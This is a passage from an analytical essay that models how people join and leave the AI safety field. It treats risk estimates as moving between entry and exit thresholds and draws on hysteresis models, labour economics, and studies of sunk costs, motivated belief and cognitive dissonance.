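The results are almost unchanged if half the variance in estimates comes from lasting differences between people, so that each person's estimate fluctuates around her own average. The field is still 14.9% of the population, its typical estimate is 33% and 55% of its members would not join today. Permanently worried people stay in the field longer because their estimates are less likely to fall, so one might expect fewer members to be below their entry threshold. But they also spend some of that time inside the band, and they are more likely than others to have joined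 before their estimates entered it.

The assumption that people's estimates move independently is harder to defend, because the same news reaches everyone at once and can move all their estimates in the same direction.

It may also be wrong to attribute the whole difference between members and outsiders to selection. Members know more about the arguments, and the arguments may have persuaded them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about it. This could be because learning about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people are more inclined to learn about it. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between the Harvard audience's estimates before the talk and how much they already knew about the arguments. This favours selection, but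 the audience was 89 people who had chosen to attend, which makes it a poor test of how knowledge affects people in general.

### A young and growing field

The results so far describe a settled population, in which as many people leave the field each year as join it. When a field first opens, nobody has had time to join and then become less worried. Everyone whose estimate is above 33% joins at once, so the field starts with 6.7% of the population and a typical estimate of 49%. Over the years, some members' estimates fall into the band, while other people's estimates rise above 33% and they join. The field grows to 14.9% of the population, and its typical estimate falls to 33%.

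The members' average estimate of risk fell because people joined when their estimates were unusually high. Beliefs in the population as a whole did not change during this time. An observer who followed only the members might wrongly conclude that experience of the field had reassured them, or that new evidence about AI was encouraging.

How long the field takes to settle depends on how quickly estimates change. If half of any deviation from the average fades within five years, the average member stays for just under five years. If half takes twenty years to fade, the average member stays for about nineteen.

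AI safety is young and growing fast. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, compared with 400 in the same author's estimate three years earlier. The later count includes more organisations, so part of the increase is not real growth. The growth rates fitted to the newer data are 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for other work, such as policy.

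To see what steady growth does, suppose that the pool of potential members grows by 25% a year, that newcomers' estimates have the same distribution as everyone else's, and that those above 33% join immediately. The equation for the share of members at each estimate becomes

m″ − um′ = (g/κ)m

where g is the growth rate, about 0.22 in continuous terms. The new term lowers the share of members inside the band, because many people have entered the pool too recently to have joined and then become less worried.

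| Pool of potential members | Time for half a deviation to fade | Members' typical estimate | Members who would not join today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Any | 33% | 55% |
| Growing by 25% a year | 5 years | 34% | 52% |
| Growing by 25% a year | 20 years | 37% | 44% |

So growth raises the average estimate, but only slightly if people update quickly. The effect is larger if they take decades to change their minds, because most members of a fast-growing field then still hold an estimate close to the one they joined with. If growth stopped, the average would drift down towards 33% and the share of members who would not join today would rise towards 55%, even if the evidence about AI stayed the same.

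## What happens when news lowers everyone's estimate

In the model so far, each person's estimate changes independently of everyone else's. But if researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, thousands of people might lower their estimates in the same week.

Suppose reassuring news lowers every estimate in the same population, where people join the field at 33% and leave at 10%. Each estimate falls by half a standard deviation, or 0.75 in log-odds, which is a little less than the engineer's fall from 30% to 15%. An estimate of 33% drops to 19%, and an estimate of 19% drops to 10%. Assume for now that the thresholds don't change and that anyone whose estimate falls below her exit threshold leaves immediately.

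### The first departures

If everyone joined and left the field at the same risk estimate, 19%, the field would start with 15.9% of the population. After the news, only people whose estimates had been above 33% would still be above 19%. They make up 6.7% of the population, so the field would lose 58% of its members at once.

With the gap between thresholds, the only members who leave are those who had been between 10% and 19%. Their share of the population is

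∫ m(u)φ(u) du = 0.025, with u running from 0.5 to 1

where φ(u) is the bell curve of the normal distribution and m(u) is the share of people at each estimate who are members. The field shrinks from 14.9% of the population to 12.4%, a loss of 17%.

After the news, everyone revises their estimate downwards, which lowers the members' average by half a standard deviation. Then the least worried members leave, which raises the average.

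| | One threshold at 19% | Joins at 33%, leaves at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Members' mean before the news | 1.53 (34%) | 1.49 (33%) |
| After everyone revises | 1.03 (20%) | 0.99 (19%) |
| After the departures | 1.44 (31%) | 1.13 (22%) |
| Members lost | 58% | 17% |

With a single threshold, departures cancel more than four fifths of the fall in the average, so an outside observer would see a much smaller field whose members seemed almost as worried as before. With the gap, individuals revise their estimates by the same amount, but departures cancel only about a quarter of the fall. The observer would then see a field of nearly the same size whose members had become a good deal less worried.

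The gap keeps doubters in the field after the news lowers their estimates. The field's size therefore changes less, but its average belief falls further because the doubters still count towards it.

Wage statistics were misleading in this way during the Covid-19 pandemic. Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), in *The Illusion of Wage Growth*, found that the median weekly earnings of full-time American workers rose 10.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2020, while unemployment soared. The median rose because low-paid workers had lost their jobs and dropped out of the figures. Among people who had kept full-time jobs all year, earnings grew almost 8 percentage points more slowly. A survey of AI safety could avoid this error by following the same people over time, including those who leave the field.

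How much protection the gap gives depends on the size of the news.

| 33% becomes | Members lost, one threshold | Members lost, with the gap | Typical estimate, one threshold | Typical estimate, with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 33% | 4% | 33% | 27% |
| 19% | 58% | 17% | 31% | 22% |
| 10% | 86% | 55% | 29% | 18% |

In the last row, the news is large enough to lower someone's estimate from the entry threshold to the exit threshold. Every member who had been inside the band leaves, and the field loses more than half its members. Dalrymple's revision was even larger. If everyone revised by as much as he did, the field would lose about 90% of its members even with the gap between the thresholds.

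A narrow band gives much less protection. If people joined at 23% and left at 16%, as in the earlier example, the news in the middle row would cause 44% of members to leave and lower the typical estimate from 34% to 28%.

### The slower decline that follows

Some of the members who remain may still leave later. Right after the news, 82% of them have estimates below 33% and would not join now, compared with 55% before. Recruitment also stops. Every outsider's estimate was below 33% before the news and is therefore below 19% after it, so no outsider is close to joining.

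Suppose the news is permanent, so that the average to which people's estimates drift back is also half a standard deviation lower. The entry threshold is then 2 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.5, and the exit threshold is 1 above it instead of 0.5. With these values, the formula for m(u) gives an eventual field size of 5.9% of the population. The members' mean estimate is 1.91 standard deviations above the new average, or 1.41 above the old one, which corresponds to a typical estimate of 30%.

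The field with the gap thus ends up 60% smaller than it was before the news. The field with one threshold shrank by 58% on the first day and then stayed that size, so the gap only delayed the adjustment. The field with the gap would stay larger permanently only if people's own estimates stopped changing after the news.

How long it lasts depends on how much those estimates move. In the table, each field's size before the news is 100. The first row with the gap uses the volatility from most of the earlier threshold calculations. In the next two rows, half of any deviation from the average fades in 20 years and 5 years, respectively.

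| Typical yearly change in a person's log-odds | At once | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, any change | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| With the gap, 0.1 | 83 | 80 | 75 | 71 | 40 |
| With the gap, 0.4 | 83 | 67 | 46 | 41 | 40 |
| With the gap, 0.7 | 83 | 49 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If estimates move by 0.1 a year, most of the adjustment takes longer than a career. If they move by 0.7, a typical year can take someone from 19% to 10% or to 33%, and the delay ends within about two years. The stability of individual opinions is therefore one of the most important unknowns in judging how stable the field is.

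Larger personal swings shorten the delay, even though they also widen the band. By the cube-root rule, doubling the volatility makes the band about 59% wider. The time to cross the band rises with the square of its width and falls with the square of the volatility, so the delay shortens by about 37%.

While the field is shrinking, its average estimate rises. The typical estimate falls from 33% to 22% when the news arrives, then climbs back to 30% as the least worried members leave and the few newcomers join at 33%. A survey of the field begun just after the news would show growing alarm, even though nothing alarming had happened and people outside the field were not becoming more worried on average.

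Departures may not look unusual either. *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* (Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren, 2007) starts from the fact that far more American workers move between sectors than the changes in the sectors' sizes require. When people are always joining and leaving a sector, it can shrink because fewer join. In the model of AI safety, once the field has settled at its new size, half as many people join each year as before the news.

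### How long such delays last elsewhere

Baley and Blanco (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, estimated how much irreversibility delays investment in equipment. They fitted a model to data on Chilean manufacturers, in which firms lose 12% of the purchase price when they sell equipment. A 1% shock to the whole economy's productivity leaves firms with too much or too little equipment for a time, and this mismatch, summed until it disappears, comes to about 2%. The total would be 1% if firms could sell equipment for what they paid, so a fairly modest loss on resale doubles the persistence of the shock.

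Part of the reason is that firms adjust in stages. A firm that has just sold some equipment is more likely to sell again than to buy, because it sold only enough to get back just inside the selling edge of its band. People can't leave a field in stages as easily, although a researcher who first goes part-time or moves to a job with mixed duties is doing something similar.

Estimates for workers are more directly relevant. Riker and Swanson (2016), in *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization*, compare studies that simulate how workers would change sectors after a lasting change in trade. In Dix-Carneiro's model of Brazil, the adjustment generally takes nine years. In a model of Denmark, only half of it happens in the first seven years. In another study, it takes more than six years in many countries but only two in the United States. If dismissing workers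 is very expensive, sectors may change size only as fast as new generations start work.

These figures come from simulations of workers in which pay changed, rather than their beliefs. They make a delay of several years plausible for AI safety, but they aren't enough to determine which row of the table is most accurate.

The model also separates news that everyone receives from changes in individual estimates, which have different effects. Caballero's *A Fallacy of Composition* shows that when firms face only independent shocks, the distribution of their positions relative to their thresholds becomes stable, even though each firm keeps moving. A large common shock pushes many firms towards the same threshold at once, and independent shocks then gradually spread them out again.

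He then simulated firms that hired workers one at a time but dismissed them six at a time. Yet total job losses and total hiring were equally volatile. Job losses became more volatile only when he made downturns rarer and sharper than upturns, and then it hardly mattered whether firms dismissed six workers at a time or one.

If someone puts the risk from AI below 50% and updates consistently, their estimate will most likely fall slightly, but occasionally it will rise sharply. If public news follows the same pattern, people will join AI safety in bursts after alarming events and leave gradually during quiet periods. This would happen even if joining and leaving were equally difficult, so fast growth and slow decline are not good evidence that the field's members find it hard to leave.

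### One public estimate and a hundred people

As a simpler example of how different thresholds affect the field, suppose 100 people all accept the same published estimate of the risk. Their entry thresholds are spread evenly from 10% to 30%, and each person's exit threshold is half her entry threshold. The published estimate then moves up and down.

| Public estimate | Who moves | Members |
|---|---|---|
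| 5% | Nobody has joined yet | 0 |
| 12% | People with entry thresholds up to 12% join | 10 |
| 20% | People with entry thresholds up to 20% join | 50 |
| 12% | Nobody leaves, because the highest exit threshold among members is 10% | 50 |
| 8% | People with exit thresholds above 8% leave | 30 |
| 12% | Nobody returns, because everyone who left needs at least 16% | 30 |

The public estimate is 12% on three occasions, but the field has 10 members on the first, 50 on the second and 30 on the third. Predicting the field's size therefore requires knowing the earlier peak of 20% and the trough of 8% as well as today's estimate.

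Physicists call this lasting effect *remanence*. An iron bar stays magnetised after the magnetic field that magnetised it has gone, and removing the magnetism takes a field in the opposite direction, called the *coercive force*. Here, membership falls from 50 back to the original 10 only if the public estimate drops to 6%. The estimate can then return to 12% without anyone joining.

A larger swing in the public estimate removes the effect of earlier, smaller ones. If the estimate now rises to 25% and falls back to 12%, the field will have 70 members, the same number as if the earlier peak and trough had never happened. At 12%, the field has between 10 and 70 members, whatever the estimate's earlier path. It can't have more than 70 because the other 30 people have exit thresholds above 12%.

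### The Preisach model

The example is a small version of the Preisach model, with each person as a switch. *Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs* (Göcke and Matulaityte, 2015) uses a diagram for firms that can also represent the people in this example. Each person is a point, with her exit threshold on the horizontal axis and her entry threshold on the vertical axis. People with no switching costs lie on the diagonal, where the two thresholds are equal, and everyone else lies above it.

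When the public estimate rises, a horizontal line moves up the diagram and everyone below it joins. When the estimate falls, a vertical line moves left and everyone to the right of it leaves. After several reversals, the border between members and outsiders looks like a staircase whose corners mark past peaks and troughs in the estimate. A new peak removes the step left by any lower, earlier peak.

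Piscitelli, Grinfeld and colleagues (1999), in *On entry and exit in response to aggregate shocks*, connected this picture to the theory of investment. They gave firms different sunk costs in a model of entry and exit like Dixit's. The market as a whole then showed remanence, meaning that a temporary shock had a lasting effect, and the market's state depended on past extremes that later, larger ones had not erased.

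Adding up different people also changes the shape of the response. One person's response has square corners, because she is either in the field or out of it. Göcke (2002), in *Various Concepts of Hysteresis Applied in Economics*, points out that the loop takes a different shape for a whole economy made up of varied firms. The formulas of Göcke and Matulaityte show what happens when the points fill the diagram evenly, with density ρ. As the public estimate rises from zero to a peak M, the number of people who join is

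½ρM²

If it then falls by an amount a, the number who leave is

½ρa²

When the estimate has fallen halfway back to zero, only a quarter of the members have left. Almost nobody leaves during the first few points of the fall, but more people leave with each further point than with the one before. A field that has held steady through a little good news may therefore shrink quickly if the good news continues.

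Option value makes the early response even weaker. Suppose uncertainty raises everyone's entry threshold by w and lowers their exit threshold by the same amount. Nobody leaves until the public estimate has fallen by more than 2w from its peak, and after that the number of departures is ½ρ(a − 2w)². If w is 2 percentage points, a fall of 4 points causes no departures, and a fall of 8 points causes as many as a fall of 4 would have caused without uncertainty. Göcke and Matulaityte compare this to the play in a loose mechanical joint, which has to be taken up before anything moves.

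They also calculated the total waste from these departures, counting the entry and exit costs of every firm that enters and later leaves. If we ignore uncertainty and the future, the total after a fall of a is ρa³/6. A fall twice as large wastes eight times as much, because it drives out four times as many firms and their average cost is twice as high. For AI safety, one large swing in opinion would waste far more training, job searching and moving than several small ones.

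The Preisach model has some empirical support in economics. *Hysteresis and Economics* (Cross, Grinfeld and Lamba, 2009) describes a study that found British employment from 1959 to 1996 bore traces of past extremes in exchange rates, oil prices and interest rates. The result barely changed when the researchers assumed different distributions of thresholds, but it is tentative because the data contained few peaks and troughs. A study of American imports from Japan found a statistically significant effect using a rough approximation of the model.

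The main obstacle in both cases is that nobody knows the thresholds. Physicists can measure them for a magnet by varying the magnetic field in a controlled experiment, as Mayergoyz and Korman explain, but economists can't do that to an economy, and firms treat their thresholds as commercial secrets. In AI safety, researchers could ask people in a survey at what risk estimates they would join and leave. The answers might be unreliable, but they would give a rough first version of the diagram.

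In the standard model, only the heights of the peaks matter, so a peak that lasts an afternoon brings in as many people as an equally high one that lasts two years. This is unrealistic for a field in which finding a job can take eight months. *A rate dependent probabilistic model of hysteresis* (2024) proposes replacing fixed switches with agents whose behaviour depends on how fast conditions change. In AI safety, a brief scare would then bring in only the few people who found a job before it passed, and its lasting effect would be smaller than the table of 100 people suggests.

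### Why equal ups and downs can enlarge a field

In the example of 100 people, the public estimate rose from 12% to 20% and then fell back to 12%, but the field grew from 10 people to 50. The rise brought in people whose exit thresholds were below 12%, so they stayed when the estimate fell.

The order of events matters, because a fall in the estimate followed by an equal rise has the opposite effect. When the estimate went from 12% to 8% and back, the field shrank from 50 people to 30. But a new field has hardly any members to lose and many potential members who have never had a reason to join, so the first large swings in the estimate will mostly enlarge it.

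The same thing happens in the larger population, where estimates differ. If alarming news raises everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation and other news quickly reverses it, the field grows by 23% from its settled size. People outside the field with estimates of 19% to 33% join if the alarming news raises their estimates above 33%, and they stay when their estimates return to where they were. If the reassuring news comes first and the alarming news reverses it, the field shrinks by 17%.

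In both cases, everyone's estimate ends where it started. But the typical member puts the risk at 31% after the alarm and at 38% after the reassurance, because by then the least worried members have left. Since each person's beliefs are the same in both cases, the difference between the two fields comes only from the order in which the news arrived.

The alarm adds more people than the reassurance removes because outsiders in the upper half of the band make up 3.5% of the population, while members in the lower half make up 2.5%. If both swings happen, in either order, the field ends up 7% larger than it began. By then, the field contains everyone above 19% and no one below it. It then drifts back to its settled size as people's own estimates keep changing.

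### When one departure leads to another

All these results assume that people decide independently once they have heard the news. Cross and colleagues consider that assumption too restrictive for economics, and it seems doubtful for AI safety, where people often share workplaces, friends and houses.

Suppose the field has 50 members after the public estimate has peaked at 20%. Their exit thresholds run evenly from 5% to 10%, so there are ten people for each percentage point. Now let each departure raise everyone else's exit threshold by c percentage points. This might happen because leaving has become less embarrassing, or because someone who leaves can recommend her former colleagues to her new employer. If the public estimate falls to E%, the number of departures D satisfies

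D = 10(10 − E) + 10cD

The first term counts the people who would leave anyway, and the second counts those who leave because others have. Solving for D gives

D = 10(10 − E)/(1 − 10c)

If E is 8 and departures have no influence, 20 people leave. With the same news, 40 people leave if each departure raises the other members' thresholds by a twentieth of a percentage point. At a tenth of a point, the formula breaks down because each departure is enough to cause another, and the whole field empties soon after the estimate drops below 10%.

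Members close to their exit thresholds are the most likely to start such a cascade, and a wide band allows many of them to accumulate. Right after the half-standard-deviation shock, the field in the larger model still has 83% of its members. But most of them would not join today, so a small change in the social cost of leaving could have a large effect.

Crowding works in the other direction. When someone leaves, one fewer person is competing for the same grants and working on the same problems, so each remaining member may be able to contribute more. *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1992) studies the corresponding effect for firms entering a market. Good news for a whole industry attracts new competitors, who limit how much any one firm can gain, whereas good news for a single firm does not attract them. In the paper's model, only industry-wide uncertainty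 makes firms wait for a better price before entering.

If each departure from AI safety lowered the other members' exit thresholds by a twentieth of a point, only 13 people in the example would leave instead of 20. Whether departures spread or stop therefore depends on which is stronger, the social effect or the crowding effect. No published work seems to measure either effect for AI safety. The social effect is probably stronger in a small group of close friends, and the crowding effect in a specialty where many applicants want the same few jobs.

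Social influence can also create hysteresis in a field where no individual has a band of inaction. Cross and colleagues describe a model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which person i is in the field when

Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + fᵢ + x

is positive, and out of it otherwise. Here x is the public news, fᵢ is the person's own inclination, sⱼ records whether person j is in the field, and Jᵢⱼ is the influence of j on i. Nobody in this model pays anything to switch. But if the influences are strong enough, people stay because their colleagues stay, and outsiders keep out because their friends do. Evidence that the whole field responds slowly to good news would therefore not prove that its members face large switching costs.

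### Losing a large funder

In these models, each member of the field can choose to stay. But if the organisation that pays her closes, her exit threshold no longer determines whether she leaves.

Suppose a funder that pays for a random 30% of the jobs in the settled field withdraws, and another funder soon offers to replace every job. If returning costs as much as joining for the first time, former members with estimates above 33% apply to return. The other 55% don't, although they would have stayed if their jobs had continued. The field ends up about a sixth smaller, even though the funding has been replaced and nobody's estimate has changed.

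The loss is greater if the funder withdraws just after the reassuring news. By then 82% of the members would not join if they were outside the field, so a 30% cut removes about a quarter of the field for good, unless the former members' estimates rise again. Both losses would be smaller if returning were easier, or if a new funder took over the jobs before anyone had to leave.

The two shocks may well happen together, because the funder reads the same news as everyone else and has thresholds of its own. In the Preisach model, each switch has a weight, which Mayergoyz and Korman interpret as the number of jobs the switch controls. A member's switch controls one job, while a large funder's may control hundreds. Suppose one funder in the example of 100 people pays for 20 of the 50 members and stops when the public estimate falls below 11%. The field would then drop from 50 people to 30, although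 every member was willing to stay until the estimate reached 10% or lower.

A funder can also make the field more stable than its members would on their own. If it has promised salaries for three years, or would keep paying until the public estimate fell to 3%, members have time to see whether the good news lasts. When a field depends on one such funder, small changes in anyone's estimate don't affect its size, so it may look steady for years and then lose much of its staff in a month.

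## When commitment changes the estimate itself

So far we have assumed that a member who stays after good news lowers her risk estimate as much as an outsider would, and stays only because of the costs of leaving and returning. Counting members can't rule out two less flattering explanations. She may be unable to bear wasting the years she has put in, or she may believe in the danger more firmly because she works on it. Only the second would keep her from recognizing that the risk has fallen, which would make the field's average estimate a worse guide to the evidence.

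### Staying to avoid waste

Staying only because of what one has already spent is the sunk cost fallacy. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known experiment on it, in which a university theatre sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at one of three randomly assigned prices. Some paid the normal $15, and others got a discount of $2 or $7, presented as a promotion. The price should not have affected attendance, because everyone could now see the same ten plays. Yet during the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

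The result is weaker than its fame suggests, because the final sample was 54 people and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that a higher price may have made the plays seem better. To avoid this problem, they sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid counting task and revealed its price, between $0.50 and $2.50, only after the sale. Buyers knew the possible prices in advance, so a high price gave them no information about the task. A higher price made people work on the task 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes.

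The effect is hard to find outside the laboratory. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite field experiments with water purification, mosquito nets and extra tutorials in which paying more did not lead people to use the product more. But a study of school uniforms in Ecuador found higher attendance where students had to pay. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, did not find the usual sunk cost bias in people deciding whether to continue a project.

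In a further experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues varied how long YouTube viewers had to wait to skip an advert. The longer wait had no significant overall effect on how long people watched, partly because more of them left before the video started. Similarly, a long and expensive job search may drive some people away from AI safety, and those who get through it may have been unusually worried or determined from the start. If members who had longer, more expensive searches also stay longer, the fallacy is only one possible reason.

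There are also sensible reasons to consider past spending. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it can carry information, affect a person's reputation, or leave her with too little money or time to do something else. For example, a researcher who has worked on a problem for two years may be close to solving it. If she has a history of abandoning projects, funders may hesitate to support her next one. And if she spent her savings on retraining for AI safety, she may not be able to afford to retrain again. The damage to her reputation and the lack of savings both make it harder for her to leave, so they are part of her switching costs. An observer who didn't know about them might wrongly accuse her of the sunk cost fallacy.

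The fallacy affects the field's size and beliefs much as a higher cost of leaving does. Suppose it lowers everyone's exit threshold from 10% to 5% in the population model, while people still join at 33%. Once the field settles, it contains 20.5% of the population instead of 14.9%, and its typical estimate is 26%. The same reassuring news as before then leads 10% of the members to leave at once, compared with 17% without the fallacy. The members' typical estimate drops to 16% because they all accept the news in full.

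### People who hold on longer than the theory recommends

Economists have also tested whether people leave a losing project when option theory implies they should. In *Holding on for too long?*, Sandri, Schade and colleagues (2010) gave entrepreneurs and other people a project that they could close down whenever they chose. Most participants seemed to understand that waiting had some value, but they kept a losing project even longer than the theory justifies. Entrepreneurs behaved much like the other participants.

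Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2012), in *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 63 farmers in Germany. Each farmer managed 20 imaginary projects, one after another. A project paid 1,000 points at first, and its income was then equally likely to rise or fall by a fixed amount in each of up to ten periods. The farmer could sell it at any time for 11,000 points. At 10% interest, that sum would earn 1,100 points a period, more than the project initially paid, so someone who ignored option value would usually sell at once.

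| Rule | Average period of sale |
|---|---|
| Ignore the value of waiting | 0.4 |
| Follow option theory | 4.4 |
| What the farmers did | 6.2 |

Option theory predicted when the farmers would sell much better than the simpler rule did, but they still waited nearly two periods too long on average. They sold too late in 52% of cases, too early in 22% and at the best time in 26%. They tolerated lower income before selling when income was more volatile, as the theory predicts. Musshoff and colleagues measured each farmer's attitude to risk with a separate set of lotteries and allowed for it in the calculations.

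The farmers had paid nothing for these projects, so a wish to avoid wasting money can't explain the extra delay, but a rule of thumb might. When the economists simulated farmers who sold after two losses in a row, the simulated farmers missed the best time to sell by about as much as the real ones. People in AI safety may also use simple rules, such as leaving after two bad years. If so, they would stay too long in some circumstances and leave too early in others.

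Unlike a career, an imaginary project involves no colleagues, affects no one else, and lasts an hour on a computer. Still, these experiments suggest that exit thresholds calculated from switching costs are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Choosing what to believe about a dangerous job

Arkes and Blumer found a hint that past spending can change beliefs as well as decisions. They asked students to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar when a competitor had just launched a better one. Of the 48 students told that the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 chose to finish it. Only 10 of 60 chose to start the project when the company had spent nothing and the whole project would cost $1 million.

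Other students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average if the company had already spent the money and 34% if it hadn't. The difference, 0.3 in log-odds, is small, and it may have arisen because students assumed that a $10 million plane would be better than a $1 million one. Arkes and Blumer ruled out this explanation for the decision to build in a follow-up experiment, but they didn't repeat the question about success. They also couldn't tell whether optimism was a cause or a result of the decision to continue.

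In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed a model in which committing to a job changes workers' beliefs about its risks. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market organisation, workers take hazardous jobs because the pay is good, then convince themselves that the work isn't dangerous, so they don't buy safety equipment when it becomes available. The model draws on the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with their actions, and may change their beliefs to relieve it.

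An invented example shows how such a belief could benefit a worker. Suppose she takes a dangerous job and, if she acknowledged the danger, would feel fear in the first year that she would pay $1,500 to avoid. In the second year, she will be able to buy equipment for $500 that prevents accidents with an expected cost of $1,200. If she persuades herself now that the job is safe, and can't easily change her mind later, she avoids the fear but won't buy the equipment, so she misses a gain of $700. The false belief leaves her $800 better off. If the equipment prevented expected losses of $3,000, she would do better to accept the fear and buy it.

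Someone who works in AI safety may find it comforting to believe that the danger is large, because the belief makes her past choices and present work seem worthwhile. Holding it barely affects her safety, since one person's estimate hardly changes whether a catastrophe happens. The main drawback is that she stays in a career that isn't her best option. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 8%, and her break-even estimate is 10%. Under the proportional rule, staying costs her a fifth of a year's pay each year, ignoring option value. If admitting that her work had become less important would feel worse than losing that much pay, she has a reason to keep believing the risk is at least 10%.

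But fear gives her a reason to lower her estimate. If she thinks the risk is high, she has to live with the thought that she and everyone she loves may die, and she could relieve that distress by deciding the danger is small. So Akerlof and Dickens's argument doesn't tell us on its own whether members will overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided something close to a test of the model. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, surveyed American employees in May 2020 who had no choice about returning to their workplaces. The University of Michigan School of Information puts the sample at more than 3,800. People due back soon were more optimistic about their risk of catching the virus at work than people due back later, and more pessimistic about their risk at home. If workplaces that reopened early were safer, that could explain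 the optimism about work but not the pessimism about home. The result suggests that an unavoidable commitment can change how people judge a danger, in this case by making them less worried about the one they were about to face.

### Debaters who came to believe their own side

People choose their jobs partly because of what they believe, so it is hard to show that a job changes beliefs. Debating competitions avoid this difficulty because the organisers randomly assign the side each person argues. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions.

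The debaters learned the topic and their side, and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the economists asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and offered money for accuracy. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, a statement might concern the share of British people who told a survey that open borders did their country more harm than good. Each statement, if true, helped one side's case.

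The two sides held the same average beliefs at the start of the competition. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it. Debaters also became more confident that their side would win in other rooms, where different people were arguing. Hearing the opposing case for an hour narrowed the gap in factual beliefs only to about 5 points. Raising the reward for accuracy tenfold had no detectable effect on the gap.

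The effect was about 21% of the average in laboratory studies, so debaters do not simply believe whatever they are asked to defend. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence. The evidence that debaters gave more money to charities on their own side was weak.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the shift occurred because debaters collected more arguments for their own side and didn't allow for that when they judged the evidence. This could happen in AI safety without anyone wanting to justify a career. A researcher paid to look for ways AI systems could deceive people will find more of them than someone paid to look for reasons they won't. Unless she corrects for this, her risk estimate will be too high. People who develop AI products look for what the systems can do for customers, and may make the opposite mistake.

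A recent test of cognitive dissonance also suggests that arguing for a position matters more than choosing it. In the classic experiment, students write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most of them oppose. Dissonance theory predicts that those who believe they chose to write it will change their attitudes most, because they can't blame anyone else. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that writing the essay did shift attitudes, but no more among students who had a choice than among those who didn't. If the same is true of careers, a researcher whose manager assigned her to a safety team may become as convinced as one who gave up another career to join.

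These experiments lasted minutes or hours. People in AI safety argue about the risk for years, which gives the effect more time to build up but also gives them more time to hear good counterarguments.

### The flying saucers that did not arrive

The most famous evidence that commitment strengthens belief is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a group whose members expected flying saucers to rescue them from a flood. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance. According to this explanation, the members had sacrificed too much to admit a mistake, so they sought new believers to reassure themselves.

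The argument depends on the group having done little recruiting before the night the prophecy failed. Kelly found in Festinger's newly opened papers that it had recruited a lot. The leader, Dorothy Martin, was trying to win over local high-school students. Her follower Charles Laughead sent announcements to magazines, and at least one printed them, although the book reported that none had.

The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Riecken joined under false pretences, and the group came to treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. When no saucer came, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead, a doctor who had just lost his job for promoting the prophecy, replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered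 up and began writing a new message, in which the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood.

Laughead states the theory almost perfectly in his reply, connecting his belief directly to what he would lose by giving it up. But he said it to comfort a man pretending to be a troubled believer, and according to Kelly's evidence, the group soon abandoned the prophecy. Later researchers who followed other groups through failed predictions mostly saw conviction or recruitment decline, including in studies of a Baha'i group and of Jehovah's Witnesses.

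In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas replies that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to a general belief in UFOs after the prediction failed, and Martin later claimed to channel messages from Jesus and extraterrestrials under the name Sister Thedra. Gulyas thinks the book's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks they do.

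Both can be right, because people can give up a prediction and keep the outlook that produced it. Someone in AI safety might stop expecting a catastrophe by a particular year without lowering her estimate of the probability that one will eventually happen. Whether she is being stubborn depends on how much her original estimate relied on the date. The 1954 case now provides almost no evidence about what committed people do when they are wrong, since about a third of the group were researchers or their paid observers.

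### When members absorb only half the news

The population model can show what would happen if commitment weakened members' response to reassuring news. Suppose the same news again lowers outsiders' estimates by half a standard deviation, but lowers members' estimates by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

Now only members whose estimates had been between 10% and 14% leave, instead of everyone between 10% and 19%. The field loses 4% of its members instead of 17%, and the members' mean falls by 0.21 standard deviations instead of 0.37.

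| Share of the news that members absorb | Members lost at once | Fall in members' mean | Typical estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 0.29 | 24% |
| Half | 4% | 0.21 | 27% |
| A quarter | 1% | 0.11 | 29% |
| None | 0% | 0 | 33% |

Switching costs alone stabilize only the size of the field. When members also resist updating on news, the field's average belief becomes more stable too. Its size also becomes much more stable, because many members who would otherwise have reached their exit thresholds never do.

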